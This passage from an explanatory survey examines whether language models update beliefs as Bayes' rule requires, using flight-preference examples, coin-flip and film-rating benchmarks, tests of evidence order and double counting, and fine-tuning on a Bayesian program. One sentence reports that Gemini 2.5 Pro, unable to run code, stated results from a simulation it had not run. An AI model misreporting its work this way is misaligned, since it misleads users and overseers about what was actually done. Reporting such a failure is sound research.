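Suppose a traveller is equally likely to want a cheap flight or a fast one. The assistant then makes five independent observations, each three times as likely if the traveller wants a cheap flight. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a cheap flight by three each time, so they reach 243 to one, or 99.6%. With a slope of 0.4, the log-odds move only 0.4 times as far, by 0.4 × 5 log 3 = 2 log 3, so the odds reach nine to one, or 90%. If the assistant acts once a goal reaches 95%, it needs three such observations with exact updating and seven with a slope of 0.4.

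The change that Bayes' rule requires depends on whose likelihoods are used. The slope measures coherence if they are the model's own, and whether the model learns at the right speed if they are the true ones. In the earlier example of noisy flight choices, the assistant assumed β = 4 when people chose with β = 1. Its slope was 1 with its own likelihoods and 4 with the true ones.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

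Imran and colleagues compared models with their own likelihoods. Each of their tests has two candidate answers, one piece of evidence and a short conversation history. In one test the history is about literary styles, the candidates are William Shakespeare and Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". The numbers come from separate prompts:

1. For the prior, the program gives the model the history followed by "My favourite author is" and reads the token probability of each name.
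2. For the likelihood, it completes that sentence with one of the names, adds "I prefer reading", and reads the probability of "social observers". It then does the same with the other name.
3. For the posterior, it puts the preference for social observers first and reads the probability of each name again.

The expected change in log-odds is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the observed change is the posterior log-odds minus the prior log-odds. Suppose the evidence raises the odds of Austen against Shakespeare from 1:2 to 3:2. The odds have tripled, so the observed change is log 3, or 1.10. If "social observers" is eight times as probable after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's, the expected change is log 8, or 2.08, and the slope is 0.53. Because the method uses ratios, it doesn't need a complete list of authors. The names in a category have the same number of tokens, so length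 doesn't bias the comparison.

GPT-4o wrote the material for ten categories, which gave 6,460 combinations of candidates, evidence and history. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed changes across these combinations. It rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 listed to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters. The slope of the relationship between expected and observed changes was below 1 for every model and ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 in the main results. The observed changes were in the expected direction 64% to 76% of the time.

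A high correlation is compatible with a low slope because correlation ignores scale. If every observed change were exactly 0.4 times the expected one, the correlation would be 1 and the slope 0.4. In general,

$$\text{slope} = \text{correlation} \times \frac{\text{standard deviation of observed changes}}{\text{standard deviation of expected changes}}.$$

Imran and colleagues preferred correlation to the average squared difference between expected and observed changes because a model that gave every token the same probability would get a perfect score on squared difference, since both changes would be zero. But the correlation coefficient can't show whether a model changes its probabilities enough, so the slope has to be reported with it.

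### Unlikely evidence or noisy measurements

Imran and colleagues leave explaining the low slopes to later research, but they suggest that the slopes may be low because the evidence strings were much less probable than the candidate names. The slope was indeed closer to 1 when the models assigned the evidence a higher probability.

Noise in the measured likelihoods could produce the same pattern. The probability of "social observers" depends partly on what the phrase implies about the speaker's favourite author and partly on how naturally it follows the words before it. The second effect is noise, and longer strings have more of it. In the example about novelists, the evidence ranges from "subtle irony" to a passage of nearly forty words, so the least probable strings are probably also the noisiest.

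Noise in the expected changes flattens the regression line. If the expected changes contain as much random noise as real variation, some of the largest are large only because of noise, and the observed changes of a perfectly Bayesian model will not follow them. Such a model would have a slope of only 0.5 and a correlation of 0.71. The Qwen model's slope of 0.48 and correlation of 0.74 are close to these values.

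The published numbers limit how much this explanation can account for. If the noise in the two measurements is random and independent, the true slope lies between the measured slope and the measured slope divided by the square of the correlation. The last column of the table applies this standard result to the larger model in each family.

| Model | Correlation | Measured slope | Highest slope that noise allows |
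|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3, 10.3 billion parameters | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 8.0 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14.8 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Pythia, 12.0 billion | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Random noise could therefore account for most, but not all, of the shortfall in these models. For the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models the limit is above 1, so noise could explain their low slopes entirely. The right correction depends on how much of the shortfall is noise. Doubling every change in log-odds would bring the Qwen model's slope close to 1 if its true slope is 0.48, but would make the model badly overconfident if its true slope is 0.87.

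Separate prompts are a likely source of such noise. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked the answers against rules of probability. When each question had its own conversation, almost every model broke almost every rule in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions came in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

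Two commercial models also came close to Bayes' rule when they gave all their numbers in one conversation. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026), GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and then learned that one of them had recently performed surgery. The models' posteriors were close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. In at least 99% of trials, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, so Bayes' rule required an infinite change in log-odds. Claude's median posterior was 95% when the likelihood question came last, and all its posteriors were 100% when that question came first. The difference between 95% and 100% is infinite in log-odds, so the update slope is useless whenever a likelihood is zero.

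### When a low slope helps

Updating less than its own likelihoods imply can help a model if those likelihoods are wrong. In the flight example, the assistant would have been exactly right if it had updated with a slope of 0.25 relative to its own likelihoods.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found signs that this happens in practice. They compared several ways for a model to take in evidence and measured how far each departed from Bayes' rule. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often did better on the task the beliefs were used for, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' own probabilities describe the world badly. Forcing such a model to update exactly by Bayes' rule could make the assistant worse.

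A model can also make the opposite error, replacing its prior with the latest evidence instead of combining the two. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system that uses a language model to look for surprising scientific results, the model had a strong prior belief in a hypothesis. After reading new experimental evidence, it gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.51. Combining the same prior with the evidence by Bayes' rule gave 0.74.

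### Coin flips

If a coin lands on heads 75% of the time, the likelihood of heads is 0.75. Because the likelihoods are known, anyone can calculate how strongly a sequence of flips supports one hypothesis about the coin's bias over another.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured the priors of small open models by giving them 50 differently worded prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and comparing the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt did little for models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Showing them flips worked better. Three flips brought their probabilities significantly closer to the coin's bias, but even 100 did not fully remove the difference. Within the Pythia family, larger models were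 no better at learning from flips, and the largest was often worse.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the deviation to miscalibrated priors rather than faulty updates. Another of their experiments complicates this. They showed the models 100 flips from a coin that landed on heads 75% of the time for the first half and 25% for the second. Ordinary Bayesian counting did not fit the models' predictions well. A version that shrinks the old counts before adding each new flip did better:

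$$h \leftarrow \gamma h + 1 \ \text{ after heads}, \qquad t \leftarrow \gamma t + 1 \ \text{ after tails}, \qquad \text{estimate} = \frac{h}{h+t}.$$

The other count is also multiplied by γ. If γ is 1, earlier flips keep their full weight. The fitted values ran from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Over a long sequence, the total weight of the flips approaches 1/(1 − γ), so Llama-3.1-8B, with a γ of 0.88, based its estimate on the equivalent of about eight flips. After instruction tuning, its γ was 0.47, equivalent to fewer than two flips.

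Forgetting of this kind is sensible if the coin might change, but an error if it never does. Because the coin in this experiment did change, the results don't show whether the models would forget as much with a fixed coin. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, also fitted a discount below 1, again with quantities that shifted over time. A person's goal is often stable within a conversation, and forgetting earlier evidence would then make inferences about it less accurate.

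A model that discounts earlier evidence also has no single update slope. In the table, each observation would again triple the odds between two goals, but the model multiplies its accumulated log-odds by 0.8 before adding each new observation.

| Observations | Odds by Bayes' rule | Odds with the discount | Slope of the total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to one | 3 to one | 1.00 |
| 5 | 243 to one | 40 to one | 0.67 |
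| 10 | 59,049 to one | 135 to one | 0.45 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to one | 228 to one | 0.25 |

The model updates perfectly on the first observation, yet however many follow, its odds never exceed 243 to one. The pattern resembles that in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), where the slope for Llama 3.1 70B started near 1 in repeated games and later fell below it, and the early plateau in experiments with flight recommendations. A slope measured after one remark may therefore say little about the slope after ten. (The calculation assumes independent observations, which repeated or correlated reports are not.)

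### BayesBench: coins and film ratings

Samanta and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their coin landed on heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and never changed. The model saw 100 flips, one per turn, and the prompt asked it to "Predict the next flip". The program took the probability of the option for heads as the model's estimate and compared it with the Bayesian answer, which starts from a uniform prior:

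$$\frac{1+\text{number of heads}}{2+\text{number of flips}}$$

After 75 heads in 100 flips, this is 76/102, or about 0.75.

The estimates usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly. Small models often stayed too close to one half, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. The small models could also give visibly different estimates when all the flips came in a single prompt.

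The wording of the question may explain part of the overshoot. As with the request for a single airport, the best guess is the most likely outcome, which is "heads" for a coin that lands on heads 75% of the time. A model trained to give the best answer may put nearly all its probability on "heads" without overestimating the coin's bias. If so, the larger models were better at choosing an answer, and the program wrongly treated that choice as a belief about the coin. Asking for the percentage of heads would help show whether the models overestimate the bias or are only giving their best guess.

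The film task is closer to goal inference. Samanta and colleagues derived four types of user from a public dataset of film ratings and described each type to the model by its average rating for every film. They replaced titles and genres with neutral labels so that the model could not rely on prior knowledge of the films. They then gave the model 50 ratings from a new user, one at a time, and along the way asked it which type the user was and how the user would rate one more film.

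The table compares three of the models with the Bayesian answers. Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so 0 is a perfect match and 100 is the maximum.

| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 47 | 66 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 45 | 53 |

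The larger models were better at identifying the user's type, and they grew more confident in the true type as ratings accumulated. They still updated more slowly than the Bayesian calculation did. Some of that lag is justified, because the calculation used the full spread of each type's ratings, while the models had only the averages.

For the next rating, the larger models' distributions were further from the Bayesian answer, even though their average predictions generally improved or levelled off as ratings came in. Overconfidence could produce this combination. Suppose the right distribution gives three stars 0.2, four stars 0.5 and five stars 0.3. A model that puts all its probability on four stars has an average only 0.1 stars too low, but its distance from the right distribution is 50. Again, the models may simply have been picking the most likely answer.

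Samanta and colleagues also told each model which type it had judged most likely and repeated the rating question. This improved some models' predictions, but modestly and unevenly. The models had evidently learned things about the user that they did not fully use when predicting the user's next rating. An assistant could likewise infer correctly that a user prefers direct flights but fail to rank direct flights first.

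Another test simulated medical triage with patients, some of whom exaggerated or played down their symptoms. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true way of describing symptoms. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, however, the models labelled 54% to 95% of "urgent" cases as emergencies.

### Reasoning models in 2026

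All the Llama and Qwen models in BayesBench answered without a reasoning phase. Filbry and colleagues compared the same model with reasoning switched on and off. In their ProteinWorld task, the prompt describes eight invented classes of protein and six experiments, and gives every probability needed to interpret the results. The model chooses an experiment, sees the result and states a new probability for each class.

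Without reasoning, open models released in 2026 often identified the most probable class but gave it too much or too little probability. By the end, the probability they gave the true class was more than 30 percentage points below that given by an exact Bayesian program choosing its own experiments. With reasoning, the models' posteriors were nearly exact however many results they had seen. Filbry and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to arithmetic slips. In a harder version, no formula gives the likelihoods, so a program has to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but, unable to run code, reported results from a simulation it had not run. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a simulation and came close to the exact program.

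Filbry and colleagues also tested models on 20 Questions, in which the model had to identify an animal. The model had to supply both the hypotheses and the likelihoods, as an assistant must when it infers goals. Reasoning again helped a great deal, but even Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for no more than ten questions.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten configurations of commercial models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The models judged which of two urns a coloured chip came from. The prompt gave the urns' contents, the prior and an instruction to use Bayes' rule. In nine configurations the median error was below 0.0001 in log-odds, so the update slope was practically 1. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, with a median error of 0.17.

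The models varied far more when they had to decide how much a piece of evidence was worth. A second participant drew a chip and reported its colour, truthfully 80% of the time. The models did not know this figure and had to choose a reliability *q*. If one urn is 70% red and the other 30%, a report of red should change the log-odds by

$$\log\frac{0.3 + 0.4q}{0.7 - 0.4q},$$

which is 0.49 for a *q* of 0.8, zero for 0.5 and 0.85 for 1. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Terra chose 0.5 in 39% of sessions and 1 in 59%. With these urns, its average change would be about 0.50, almost exactly right. But in nearly every session its slope would be either 0 or 1.7, so a correct average slope can conceal errors in both directions.

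Some models also weighted the same report differently depending on who made it. GPT-5.6 Luna, at high reasoning effort, treated the report as worthless in 46% of sessions when the prompt described the participant as Black and in 9% when it described the participant as white. An assistant that handled users' remarks this way would learn some people's goals more slowly than others'. The difference nearly disappeared when Arnold and colleagues scored the stated reliability and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. Over twelve rounds, Luna at low effort raised its estimate of the participant's reliability from 0.51 to 0.76. Its updates followed the same formula as the Bayesian answer for BayesBench's coin. After eleven reports of which 80% were true, that formula gives 0.75.

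Reasoning also helps when the model has to weigh strong and weak evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time while the others showed red half the time. Pressing a button and seeing red multiplies the odds that it is the special one by 1.8. Seeing green divides them by five, so one green cancels almost three reds, and counting only the reds gives the wrong answer. After 15 presses, the button GPT-5 chose had an average posterior probability of being the special one of 52% without extended reasoning and 80% with it. Part of the increase came from better choices of what to press, but across eight models, extended reasoning raised success by 10.9 percentage points through better use of evidence and by only 3.0 points through better choice of evidence.

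### Under-updating and over-updating compared

| Evidence | Models | Source of the probability | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about preferences (Imran and colleagues) | Pretrained, up to 14.8 billion parameters | Token probabilities from separate prompts | Too little movement, partly or mostly noise |
| Flips of a fixed coin (Samanta and colleagues) | Instruction-tuned, 3 to 70 billion | Probability of the option for heads | Too little in small models, often too much in larger ones |
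| Film ratings, for the user's type (Samanta and colleagues) | The same | Probabilities of option letters | Too little, partly because the models had less information |
| Protein experiments (Filbry and colleagues) | Open models from 2026, reasoning off | Stated probabilities | Too much or too little |
| Protein experiments, simple version (Filbry and colleagues) | The same, reasoning on | Stated probabilities | Almost none |
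| Chips from an urn (Arnold and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 and recent Claude models | Stated probabilities | Almost none in nine of ten configurations |

Larger models were more coherent in the tests with sentences, no better in Gupta and colleagues' coin test, and more prone to overshoot in BayesBench, so size alone does not explain why the results differ. The sentence and coin tests mainly used pretrained models, whose token probabilities predict how a text continues, while BayesBench asked instruction-tuned models to choose an answer. These differences in method could make the same strength of belief look too weak in one test and too strong in another.

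Many of the smaller models tested up to 2025 updated too little, and models that discount old evidence over a long conversation may still do so. Models from 2026 that reason before answering update by almost exactly the right amount when the prompt gives them the likelihoods. When they have to judge the strength of the evidence themselves, they can update too much or too little.

A user's remarks come without likelihoods, so goal inference belongs to the second case. The 20 Questions results are the closest evidence, but they involve yes-or-no facts, such as whether an animal swims, while a remark like "something light, maybe" fits many goals to different degrees. A designer can estimate the slope by collecting conversations with people whose goals are known and comparing the model's log-odds with how often each goal turned out to be true. The comparison has to cover late turns as well as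 early ones, because a correction that works after the second remark may be far too weak after the tenth.

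## Order, repetition and dependence among pieces of evidence

Whether a model has updated too little depends on how much evidence it had, and five observations do not always amount to five pieces of evidence. Suppose an assistant thinks travellers are equally likely to want cheap flights or fast ones, and that people pick a flight that suits them 75% of the time. A single cheap choice then multiplies the odds of "cheap" by three. Three travellers each give the assistant five signs that they want cheap flights:

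- Ana pays for five separate trips herself and picks a cheap flight each time.
- Ben says "cheap" five times in one conversation.
- Carla books five cheap flights for work, where her employer's budget allows nothing else.

The likelihood of all five signs under a goal *g* follows from the chain rule:

$$P(u_1,\dots,u_5 \mid g) = P(u_1 \mid g)\,P(u_2 \mid u_1, g)\cdots P(u_5 \mid u_1,\dots,u_4, g)$$

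Ana's choices are independent once her goal is fixed, so each one triples the odds, bringing them to 243 to one. After saying "cheap" once, Ben would probably repeat it whichever goal he had, perhaps because the assistant ignored him. His later remarks are then equally probable under both goals, so the odds stay at three to one, although repetition can add a little evidence by ruling out a slip of the tongue. Carla would have booked the cheap flights under either goal, so the odds for her own taste stay even. Her bookings are still strong evidence about her next work trip, because the same budget will apply.

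An assistant often doesn't know whether a traveller has a budget. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance, regardless of the traveller's taste, that an employer's budget forces every choice to be cheap.

| Cheap choices so far | Odds of "cheap" with no budget | Odds of "cheap" if there may be a budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to one | 2.0 to one |
| 2 | 9 to one | 2.6 to one |
| 5 | 243 to one | 1.9 to one |
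| 10 | 59,049 to one | 1.2 to one |

Each cheap choice after the second makes it less likely that the traveller personally prefers cheap flights. Someone with that preference would still occasionally pick a fast flight, so an unbroken run of cheap choices suggests that the traveller is limited by a budget. After five cheap choices, the probability of a budget has risen from 20% to 68%.

### Order invariance and the martingale property

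If the goal stays fixed and each observation depends only on the goal, the order of the observations doesn't matter, because Bayes' rule adds up their log-likelihood ratios. More generally, a sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use de Finetti's theorem to connect exchangeability to Bayesian inference. If a model's predictions for an infinite sequence are exchangeable, the model behaves as though it were inferring some hidden quantity by Bayes' rule.

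Observations can be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order, without being independent. Carla's five bookings all have the same cause, but reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. An assistant can therefore ignore the order of the bookings correctly and still overcount the evidence by treating them as five independent observations.

Bayesian beliefs also have the martingale property, which means that the expected future belief equals the present belief. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.60 that a traveller wants cheap flights. The traveller will next choose either a cheap flight, with probability 0.55, or a fast one, with probability 0.45. A cheap choice would raise the belief to 0.82, and a fast choice would lower it to 0.33. The expected belief is 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.33, which is about 0.60. If the assistant expected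 its belief to rise on average, it should already have raised it.

*Martingale Score* (2025) turns this into a test that doesn't require correct answers. It measures how well a model's initial belief predicts the change in that belief. For a Bayesian, the initial belief should not predict the change at all. The paper calls it belief entrenchment when high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further. Noise complicates the test, because a belief that a model happens to overstate will tend to fall at the next report. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for this by using the report from one step earlier.

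The martingale test detects updates in a predictable direction but is poor at detecting whether updates are the right size, so it can easily miss under-updating. If the assistant in the example moved only half as far in log-odds as it should (an update slope of 0.5), its expected belief after the next choice would be 0.606 instead of 0.600.

Falck and colleagues applied the idea to models from 2020 to 2023, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed the models 50 simulated coin flips and had them generate more. A model that has learned the coin's bias should predict the same share of heads for the last generated flip as for the first. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian program over 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but departures were more frequent over 100 flips.

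The agreement over short sequences was limited to coins. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property within 50 generated values. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both violated it on written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn from examples in a prompt in a Bayesian way.

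Falck and colleagues recognised that the failures over long sequences are weaker evidence than those over short ones. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it will make at least one in 22% of runs of 25 steps and 63% of runs of 100. The models in the experiments were also continuing random sequences, which is a different task from interpreting a user's remarks.

*From Drift to Coherence* later had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same ordinary multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers left in the prompt. Those answers contain no new information about the question, so the model's probabilities should not have drifted on average. The probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the prompt with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift.

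### When order should matter

Order matters if the person's goal may have changed. Suppose a traveller makes three cheap choices and one fast one. If the goal is fixed, the probability that the traveller prefers cheap options is 0.90 in any order. If the preference has a 10% chance of switching between one choice and the next, Bayes' rule gives 0.63 when the fast choice comes last and 0.89 when it comes first. Order also matters when a remark refers back to an earlier one, as in "actually, the other one". An experiment on order effects therefore has to establish that the goal is fixed and that each piece of evidence can be understood without the others.

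Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave models reports from two sources that disagreed about something that can change, such as an object's location. They independently varied which observation was more recent and which report the model read first. GPT-6 Sol chose a state almost 100 percentage points more often when the more recent observation supported it, and the order of the reports made practically no difference. Qwen3.5-27B favoured the more recent observation by 52 points, but also favoured the report it read last by 44 points. InternVL3.5-14B instead favoured the report it read first, by 39 points.

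Other experiments from 2026 found that the order of evidence affected models' responses even when it was irrelevant to the question. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence at different points among neutral filler. In four models (counting Qwen3's two modes separately), the evidence shifted stated beliefs more when it came first. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models balanced evidence for and against their existing beliefs. The models were more likely to keep those beliefs when the supporting evidence came first.

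Lei and Cooper showed language models points on an unknown curve, one at a time. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves, ends in the same state whatever the order of the points, but the language models' final confidence depended on the order. Their confidence fell before it recovered, and it reached its lowest point later when the least informative points came first. A model that sees the least informative points first may remain confident in a poor early guess for longer than it should.

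The result was milder with evidence from real events. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) presented testimony from historical trials at London's Old Bailey in three rounds, with either the prosecution's or the defence's best evidence first. Models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were only partly insensitive to the order.

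### Copies and new observations

Many models are more likely to accept a claim when more reports repeat it, even when the reports are copies. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, invented false claims about fictional people and showed them to models as news reports. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when shown one report and 71% when shown three identical reprints from different outlets. For phi4 the figures were 21% and 90%. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story did not significantly change either model's acceptance rate.

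The same note reduced the share of claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted after three reprints from 76% to zero. That looks like an overcorrection, since the model accepted 64% of the claims after a single report, and three copies are at least as strong evidence as one. This may be partly because the model had to answer true or false. When it could also answer "Unsure", it chose that answer for 89% of the single reports and for every set of reprints with the note.

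Zhang and colleagues separated repetition from new evidence more finely. They repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same observation, and then gave the second speaker an observation of their own. Only the last change adds evidence. The table shows how much the models' choices changed as a result, in percentage points.

| Model | Same report repeated | Same observation from another speaker | Separate observation |
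|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

GPT-5.4 comes closest to the right pattern. Repetition considerably affected Claude Opus 4.7's answers. It shifted GPT-6 Sol's answers in the opposite direction to a new observation, as though repeating a report made it less credible. These are changes in how often a model chose an answer, so they do not show whether its probabilities moved by the right amount.

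The layout of a prompt can have an effect similar to repetition. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and Wang gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence in the same order, either as one record or as four. When the words came from a single document, splitting them into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. When they came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Some of this was due to the extra headings and separators. With those held constant, the effects shrank to at most 13 points but were in the same direction.

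The direction of the effect was less reliable in a test with invented product reviews. For Qwen3-8B, merging four independent sources appeared to increase their influence slightly, by 4 points on average, which is the wrong direction. Their influence fell by 41 points with the evidence in one order and rose by 50 points in the reverse order.

An assistant's memory raises the same issue. If it stores Ben's five remarks as five entries, a model may treat them as five separate reasons to think he wants a cheap flight. Storing Ana's five trips as a single summary could lead the model to give them too little weight.

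### The cost of counting each source once

The obvious remedy of telling a model to count each source once assumes that everything from one source is a copy. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this remedy in late October 2026 on problems with known answers. Two sources each give three reports about a yes-or-no question, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The dependence δ is the correlation between the errors of two reports from the same source. At δ = 0 the reports err independently, and at δ = 1 all three reports from a source always agree.

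The prompt gives every number in this set-up, so a program can compute the exact posterior. The table shows how many independent reports would provide as much evidence as three agreeing reports from one source. It also shows the probability of "yes" if all six reports say yes and the prior is 0.5.

| Dependence δ | Worth of three agreeing reports | Exact probability | Probability if each source counts once | Average squared error of counting once |
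|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.976 | 0.775 | 0.044 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.892 | 0.775 | 0.023 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.829 | 0.775 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0 |

The prompt fully described the dependence among pieces of evidence but gave no instruction about double counting. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 was within 0.001 of the exact posterior on 2,974 of 2,976 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol on 2,975.

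Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Both models followed the instruction on every problem, which made their answers less accurate wherever δ was below 1. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Six agreeing reports therefore give odds of 41 to 1, but following the instruction leaves only two of them, which give 3.4 to 1. The models' average squared error rose from nearly zero to 0.044.

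The instruction had different effects on weaker models. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning disabled, gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. Counting them once made its answers less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were fully dependent. GPT-6 Luna, without reasoning, tended to repeat the prior. The instruction improved its answers when the reports were independent, although it almost never computed what the instruction asked for. A gentler note, which said that copies add nothing and that other reports from the same source may add something, barely harmed any of the four models.

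A designer who doesn't know how dependent the evidence is should therefore prefer the gentler note, or test the strict instruction on the model they are using. Goal inference is also harder than these problems, because nobody states the correlation between a user's remarks. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence with words such as "weak" or "strong" instead of numbers, Opus was within 0.001 of the full-information posterior on 319 of 998 problems, and Sol was that close on 435.

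### Can a small update be the right one?

Under-updating could be a sensible response to dependence. Remarks in one conversation often share a cause, such as the person's mood, a misread price or the wording of the assistant's question. If *k* observations have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With ρ = 0.25, five observations are worth 5/2, or 2.5. If each would triple the odds by itself, the five together should raise even odds to about 16 to one, not 243 to one. A model that did this would have an update slope of 0.5 by a standard that assumes independence, and it would be right. However many observations arrived, they would never be worth more than 1/ρ, or four.

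The formula is exact for normally distributed errors and only approximate for others. For three agreeing yes-or-no reports with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 1.88, but the exact value in the double-counting study is 1.70.

This defence does not cover several of the low slopes measured. Correlation between observations cannot reduce the weight of a single observation, so it cannot explain the slopes of 0.30 to 0.48 that Imran and colleagues found after one piece of evidence, though noise may. Flips of a fixed coin are independent by design, so correlation also cannot justify the estimates of the small models in BayesBench that stayed too close to one half. The defence is more plausible for film ratings, because one viewer's ratings may be correlated in ways that the four user types do not capture.

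Even when observations are correlated, a model may discount them for the wrong reason. With ρ = 0.25, the correct slope is 0.50 after five observations and 0.31 after ten. The slope declines in much the same way if a model gives older observations less weight, but equally correlated observations should all get the same weight. Moving one contrary choice from the end of the sequence to the beginning would distinguish discounting for correlation from discounting by age.

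A stronger test changes the dependence and keeps everything else the same. Shao and colleagues estimated the weight *A* that a model gives a source whose three reports agree, and the weight *S* it gives a source whose reports split two to one. They then compared two levels of dependence, shown here as subscripts:

$$D = A_{0.3}\,S_{0.6} - A_{0.6}\,S_{0.3}$$

A model that ignores dependence has the same weights at both levels, so *D* is zero. *D* is also zero for a model that shrinks all its weights by a common factor when dependence rises. Under the exact calculation, a split source is always worth one report, so *D* is 1.70 − 1.27, or 0.43. Opus and Sol both scored 0.43. Haiku scored 0.22 and Luna −0.04, neither clearly different from zero. Opus and Sol still had clearly positive scores when the prompt described the dependence only in words, so their discounts responded to the dependence.

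In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two reports with the same author and stated result, one passing on an earlier observation and the other describing a new one. After ordinary training on correct probabilities, the difference between Qwen3-4B's responses to the two was only about 3% of what it should have been. The researchers then added penalties for changing a prediction after a copy, and for responding differently to the same new observation depending on how many copies came before it. The figure rose to 78%. The model's response to new observations remained about as accurate as before, so it had not just learned to update less. However, the prompts stated where each report came from, which users seldom do.

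A comparable test for goals would give a model the same five cheap bookings with different explanations. The odds should rise a great deal if Ana paid for separate trips herself, only as much as one booking justifies if the five entries are copies of one booking, and hardly at all if Carla's employer set the budget. A model that updates by the same amount in all three cases is not accounting for dependence, even if its average update is the right size.

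Liu and colleagues prove that if the same text can arise from different origins, no rule based on text alone can always recover which records share an origin. For example, a bare log of five cheap bookings could belong to Ana or Carla, so the assistant needs a record of who paid, or it has to ask.

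## Teaching a model to update from a Bayesian assistant's guesses

A model whose updates are the wrong size can be trained on examples of good updating. This requires a task simple enough for a program to compute the right update exactly. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) used a task in which an assistant recommends flights and learns a traveller's preferences only from their choices. Most of the language models they tested learned little from those choices. Fine-tuning on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian program improved them a great deal and worked better than fine-tuning on the right answers, even though many of the program's recommendations were wrong.

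### The flight recommendation task

Each conversation has five rounds. In every round, the assistant sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of each of three flights, and recommends one. The simulated traveller then says whether the recommendation was right and which flight they prefer.

A traveller has a weight for each feature, which can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 for price is a strong preference for cheap flights, and a weight of 0.5 is a weak preference for expensive ones. With every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, the traveller's score for a flight is

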